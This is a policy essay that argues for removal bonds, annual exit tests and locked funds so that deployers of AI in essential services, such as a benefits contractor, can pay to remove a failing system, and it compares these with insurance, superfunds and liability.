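A liability policy compensates people the insured company has hurt, whereas a removal bond pays to take the system out and restore the work. Suppose a contractor's model wrongly refuses $3.0 million of benefit claims. The contractor has $5.0 million of liability cover, and removing the model would cost $5.06 million. The insurer pays the claimants $3.0 million, but nobody can claim the remaining $2.0 million for new software or retraining.

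Insurance for harm caused by AI is becoming harder to get. In 2026 more than 60 US insurers applied to exclude AI from upcoming policies, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Most current business policies still cover AI because insurers wrote them before AI use spread. Specialist AI policies exist, but the largest pay only $25 million to $50 million.

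Several proposals would rebuild this market. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that has to pay claims has a reason to judge risk accurately. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, written with two colleagues, proposes an insurer owned by the leading developers, which would set standards and review members' incidents. (All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance.)

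*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance with an industry pool for recurring losses and federal reinsurance for rare, enormous ones. The proposal is based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which US reactor owners buy private insurance and share larger losses up to a legal cap. CSIS also favours a federal backstop, but wants the government to build a database of AI incidents first.

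These schemes could help with removal indirectly. Some insurers already ask customers how they govern their AI before selling them cover. An insurer could also ask when staff last did a full day's work without the model, and charge more if they never have.

### A superfund, and security for data centres

In *Building an AI Superfund*, Frazier (2024) suggests making AI companies pay for the public costs of AI after the damage is done. The proposal is based on a Vermont law that makes the largest emitters of greenhouse gases pay a share of the state's climate costs. An AI version might make developers pay for recovery from cyberattacks, or make companies that adopt AI quickly pay to support workers who lose their jobs.

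Vermont can start from tonnes of greenhouse gas when it works out each company's share, but there is no comparable unit for an AI developer's share of a rise in cyberattacks. Frazier acknowledges that the scheme depends on working out the shares fairly. A superfund also collects late, so a company that has already failed can't pay its share, which is the problem a bond is supposed to fix.

The proposals closest to a mining bond concern data centres. Columbia Law School's *Decommissioning Data Centers* argues that owners should have to provide a cleanup plan and a bond, because an AI slump could leave enormous specialised buildings empty. Susquehanna County in Pennsylvania already requires owners to decommission a data centre, including its cabling, electrical parts and hazardous materials, within twelve months of the end of its useful life, and to post a bond for the work.

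Since 2025, Ohio's electricity rules have required data centres of 25 megawatts or more to pay for most of the power capacity they reserve, provide security if their credit is weak, and pay a fee to leave early. These rules protect other electricity customers from the cost of unused power lines, but they don't secure money for clearing the site.

Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal-news site, argue against a general requirement because a buyer might turn an empty data centre, with its strong floors and power supply, into a warehouse or light factory, whereas a used oil well has no comparable second use. They would reserve bonds for projects with unusually high closing costs, little prospect of reuse, a long life and a real chance that the public would have to pay.

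That seems a sensible test, provided the regulator checks who would receive the resale value. Suppose clearing a site costs $20 million and the building would then sell for $15 million. The county's net cost is $5 million if it receives the proceeds, but $20 million if they go to a bank that holds a mortgage on the building. A regulator should subtract resale value from a bond only if it has first claim on the proceeds.

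### Assurance bonds in theory

The idea of taking a deposit against harm that nobody can yet predict comes from environmental economics. In *A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management* (1990), Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings propose that anyone starting a risky project should deposit the estimated cost of the worst damage it could do. The deposit earns interest. The regulator spends as much as it needs on repairing any damage and returns the rest:

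refund = bond − damage

Such a deposit, if equal to the worst-case damage, would solve the judgment-proof problem. The company would have already handed over enough to cover any damage it might do, so it would gain a dollar for every dollar of damage it avoided. The deposit would also shift the burden of proof from the regulator to the company. To get money back early, the company would have to show that the project is safer than feared.

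Setting the deposit at the estimated worst case gives the company a reason to pay for research that could lower the estimate. Suppose the estimate is $100 million, the company borrows at 8% and the deposit earns 3%. Holding the deposit then costs the company $5 million a year. If a study persuaded the regulator that the worst case was only $40 million, the yearly cost would fall to $2 million, saving the company $3 million for every remaining year of the project.

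*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (1993), by Jason Shogren, Joseph Herriges and Ramu Govindasamy, describes several problems with requiring bonds. A bond works well when both parties can observe the damage and agree on its cost, but badly when the worst case is unknown or irreversible. Many companies also can't borrow enough to post a large bond, even for a project that would benefit everyone. The regulator also faces moral hazard, a temptation to misbehave because somebody else bears the cost. If it can keep the money by declaring that damage occurred, it may do so too readily.

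These limits probably make bonds unworkable for catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models. Nobody can state the worst case with any confidence. At the interest rates above, a $100 billion deposit would cost $5 billion a year, while OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of insurance in total, according to CSIS. Bonds work better for removal, because a planner can list the integrations, staff and records involved and revise the cost estimate every year. The size of a removal bond should therefore be based on the cost of removal, and other rules should cover the worst imaginable harm.

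### A draft requirement

The Mondaq commentary lists what a workable rule must cover: which forms of security are acceptable, how to calculate the amount and when to update it, how to handle changes of ownership and default, and how the security is accessed and released. An AI rule also needs to specify who is covered, define an end state and require a test. The periods and percentages below are proposals.

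| Clause | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Coverage | This rule applies to a deployer whose AI system supports a service that people cannot safely go without for five working days. |
| End state | The deployer must state in advance how fast and accurately the work must run without the system, which records it will correct and which decisions it will reopen. |
| Estimate | The deployer must estimate what an outside firm would charge to reach the end state, list anything left out, and add 50%. |
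| Revision | The deployer must update its inventory and estimate every year, and within 30 days of any change that raises the estimate by a fifth. |
| Tested exit | Once a year, on a date that an outside tester chooses, the deployer must handle a full day's work without the system, plus a sample of rare cases. |
| Running money | The deployer must keep enough in a locked fund to run the system for as long as the exit takes. |
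| Guarantee | The deployer must provide cash, a bank's letter of credit or a surety bond for the full amount. Its own promise does not count, and nor does the developer's. |
| Exemption | A body that taxes fund, or a firm whose capital a financial supervisor tests, need not provide a guarantee. It must meet every other clause. |
| Sale | A buyer must provide its own guarantee before the seller's ends. |
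| Default | If the deployer is insolvent or 30 days late in starting a required removal, the regulator may call the guarantee. It may spend the money only on reaching the end state and must return the rest. |
| Release | The regulator must release 40% when the replacement carries the full workload, 30% when the deployer has corrected records and reopened decisions, and 30% after a year at the agreed accuracy. |

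The coverage clause depends on what the system is used for, not on how powerful the model is. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that a threshold based on a model's characteristics gradually covers smaller firms, because frontier models soon become ordinary. Such a threshold would also be a poor guide to how hard a system is to remove, since an old, cheap model that decides who gets housing support may be harder to remove than the newest model in a marketing department.

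The estimate uses an outside firm's prices because the regulator will need the money only when the deployer can't do the work itself. An estimate based on the deployer's own salaried engineers would be too low, because they will have left by then.

A tax-funded agency gains little from a surety bond, because the government would pay for the removal anyway. It still needs the annual test, since a large budget can't restore a lost skill in five days. The exemption for banks and insurers is riskier. Coal companies also passed a financial test before their self-bonds failed, but that test looked at past accounts, whereas a bank's supervisor keeps checking its finances and can intervene early. A regulator that doubts the supervisor should remove banks and insurers from the exemption.

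The default clause addresses the regulator's temptation to keep the money. An independent expert should also settle any dispute over whether the deployer has reached the end state, within a fixed time such as 60 days. The regulator may also be tempted not to call a bond because doing so would close a struggling company. Publishing every missed deadline would make such inaction harder to hide.

### What the bond would cost

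Suppose the benefits agency hands its claims work to a private contractor, with the same AI model, caseworkers and costs. The contractor isn't exempt, so it has to buy a bond. The table uses the removal costs from the earlier cost model plus the 50% contingency, and an assumed surety charge of 2% a year.

| Year | Removal cost, $ million | Bond, $ million | Yearly fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.65 | $33,000 |
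| 2 | 2.13 | 3.20 | $64,000 |
| 3 | 3.12 | 4.68 | $94,000 |
| 4 | 4.09 | 6.14 | $123,000 |
| 5 | 5.06 | 7.59 | $152,000 |

The five fees add up to about $465,000. In year 5 the bond is about $7.6 million, and its fee adds nearly a third to the $480,000 a year the contractor pays to run the model. The contractor would presumably include the fee in the price it charges the agency, so taxpayers would be buying insurance against the contractor's failure. They may still want that insurance, but they should know they are paying for it.

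The 2% rate is an assumption taken from mine and well bonds, because there is no established market for this kind of promise. The year-5 fee would be $76,000 at 1% and $380,000 at 5%.

A 50% contingency covers an ordinary overrun but not a disastrous one. If the removal ran 27% over budget, the average in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's sample of IT projects, it would cost $6.4 million, well within the bond. If it ran 200% over, like the worst sixth of those projects, it would cost $15.2 million, and the bond would cover half.

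The contingency also gives some protection against a missed review. In the cost model, removal costs $7.1 million in year 7 and $8.1 million in year 8. A bond last revised in year 5 would still cover the modelled cost in year 7, with almost nothing left for surprises, but would fall short in year 8.

The fee gives the contractor only a weak reason to make removal cheaper. Each $1 million the contractor cuts from the removal cost reduces the bond by $1.5 million and the fee by $30,000 a year. Retiring one unnecessary integration in year 5 would cut the fee by about $1,800 a year. Keeping all the caseworkers in practice would cut it by about $61,000 but cost $200,000. The annual test probably matters more, since failing it is embarrassing and a regulator can act on the result.

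The locked fund is much cheaper than the bond. A fund of $400,000 would pay to run the model for the ten months the contractor needs to replace it. If the contractor could earn 10% on that money elsewhere and the fund earns 3%, holding the fund costs $28,000 a year in forgone earnings, less than a fifth of the bond's fee.

### Four alternatives to a bond

A regulator could rely on something simpler. Suppose the contractor fails in year 5 with $1.0 million left, and no lender has first claim on that money. The next table compares the funds that would be available for the $5.06 million removal.

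| Rule | Money available | Would anyone know that the exit works? |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | At most $1.0 million | No |
| Ordinary liability | At most $1.0 million, after a court case | No |
| Technical assurance alone | At most $1.0 million | Yes |
| Shared fund | $5.06 million, if the fund has it | Only if the fund requires a test |
| Bond and annual test | $5.06 million | Yes |

Having no new rule is the cheapest option and the right one for most uses of AI. A deployer that would suffer most from being unprepared already has a reason to prepare, and the market may make switching cheaper every year. The case for a rule is stronger here because the claimants would suffer, and they didn't choose the contractor.

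Ordinary liability lets the agency sue for breach of contract. That can give a rich contractor a reason to comply, but a court can't collect $5.06 million from a company with $1.0 million, and other creditors will want a share of that money. Dattani and colleagues add that courts are slow and that most cases end in settlements instead of expert investigations. The stronger liability in the SAFE AI Act would fall on developers for what their models do to third parties, so it may not apply to a contractor that ran out of money.

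Technical assurance is already spreading faster than financial assurance. The White House has given developers of the most capable models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Ball proposes voluntary certification that would protect participating developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. These checks mostly cover model safety, and auditors would need different skills to judge whether a benefits office can manage without a model. An annual exit test would check this. It could also make removal much cheaper, because a contractor that has rehearsed will have found most of the missing integrations, but it wouldn't provide any money to pay for the work.

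A shared fund could cost its members less than separate bonds. If 100 similar contractors each paid $60,000 a year, the fund would collect $6.0 million, enough for one failure. Separate bonds would cost them $15.2 million a year. But two failures in the first year would cost $10.1 million and leave the fund $4.1 million short. Members would also have less reason to be careful than a contractor whose surety monitors it. A fund may suit small deployers that no surety will accept, as long as the regulator caps each member's coverage and requires every member to pass the exit test.

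### Objections to bonding AI

A bond could keep small companies out of public work. A surety that doesn't trust a new contractor may demand the full $7.59 million as collateral. If the contractor could have earned 10% on that money, it would lose $759,000 a year on top of the $152,000 fee, for a total of $911,000. That is nearly twice what it pays to run the model, and few young companies could afford it. Large suppliers would then win the contracts, which might leave the agency more dependent than before. Evidence from Texas oil wells suggests that bonds push out the smallest companies first.

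The bond starts small, at $1.65 million in year 1, which would cost $198,000 even with full collateral. An agency could also split the work between two contractors, hold back part of each payment in a locked account, or cover the cost of the bond when it wants a new supplier to compete. If a company still can't get a guarantee for an essential service, the refusal may be a warning about the company, or it may only mean that the surety doesn't understand AI. The shared fund should therefore be open to contractors that pass the test but can't find a bond.

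The lack of data is a more serious problem. CSIS reports that generative AI fails three of the nine criteria insurers use to judge whether a risk is insurable: the maximum possible loss, how often losses occur, and whether the insurer can see what its customer is doing. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists eight things insurers would need in order to cover AI agents, starting with incident data.

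A removal bond avoids some of these difficulties. The surety knows its maximum loss because the bond amount is fixed. It mainly has to judge whether the contractor will stay solvent and finish the work, as sureties do in other industries. It also pays only when a removal is necessary and the deployer can't pay. Suppose a flaw forces 400 deployers to remove the same model, at $5.06 million each. The total cost is about $2.0 billion, but if 2% of the deployers, or eight, can't pay, sureties owe only about $40 million. An insurer that covered the harm from the flaw might face 400 claims.

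That calculation assumes that deployers' finances don't depend on AI. If most of them were young AI companies and the flaw ruined their business, far more than 2% would fail. Sureties would also have no record of what removals cost, so early fees would be partly guesswork. The regulator should publish the estimated and final cost of every removal under the rule.

Bonds might also slow the adoption of useful AI. CSIS argues that many businesses treat activities they can't insure as forbidden. If a model saves the contractor $2.0 million a year, the $152,000 fee takes about 8% of the savings and is unlikely to deter it. If the model saves only $200,000, the fee takes about three-quarters, and the contractor may decide not to use AI at all. Claimants may lose out as a result, because they benefit from faster decisions even though the contractor's accounts don't include that benefit. But it may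 also be the right result, since a system that saves $200,000 a year and would cost $5.06 million to remove isn't worth using unless removal is very unlikely. A regulator can't tell which is true without measuring how quickly and accurately claimants get their benefits.

Money can't undo every harm. A bond won't return a child to a family that the state wrongly separated, or recover a model's weights once copies have spread. A company might even treat its bond as a price for doing damage. Regulators need rules that prevent such harm, such as approval before release, a ban on certain uses or a human decision before anything irreversible happens. A legislature can require a removal bond alongside these rules, but it would be a mistake to require one instead of them.

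### Where a bond would be worth it

A bond makes sense only if people outside the organisation would suffer from a failed removal, the service can't stop for long, and the deployer might be unable to pay. If any of these conditions is missing, a cheaper requirement is usually enough.

| Deployment | Sensible requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A marketing firm drafts text with AI | None | The firm bears almost all the loss |
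| A large bank screens payments for fraud | Annual exit test | Customers need the service, but a supervisor already watches the bank's capital |
| A public hospital books urgent appointments | Annual test and locked fund | Taxes stand behind it, but patients can't wait for a new budget |
| A small contractor decides benefit claims | Test, locked fund and bond | Claimants bear the harm and the contractor could fail |
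| A developer publishes a dangerous model's weights | Approval before release | No deposit can bring the copies back |

The surety's $152,000 fee is 3% of the $5.06 million removal cost. Leaving aside any change in the contractor's behaviour, the bond is therefore worth buying if the contractor has more than a 3% chance each year of leaving the removal unpaid. That is quite plausible for a young company with one public contract. The chance is probably much lower for an established company with many customers, and the test and the locked fund may then be enough.

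A regulator could require inventories, annual tests and locked funds in the first year, and bonds two years later. By then, sureties could base their prices on exit times measured in the tests. The delay would leave the weakest contractors without a guarantee for two years. To limit this risk, the regulator could require bonds immediately for new contracts, where the first year's fee is only $33,000 and the contractor can include it in its bid.
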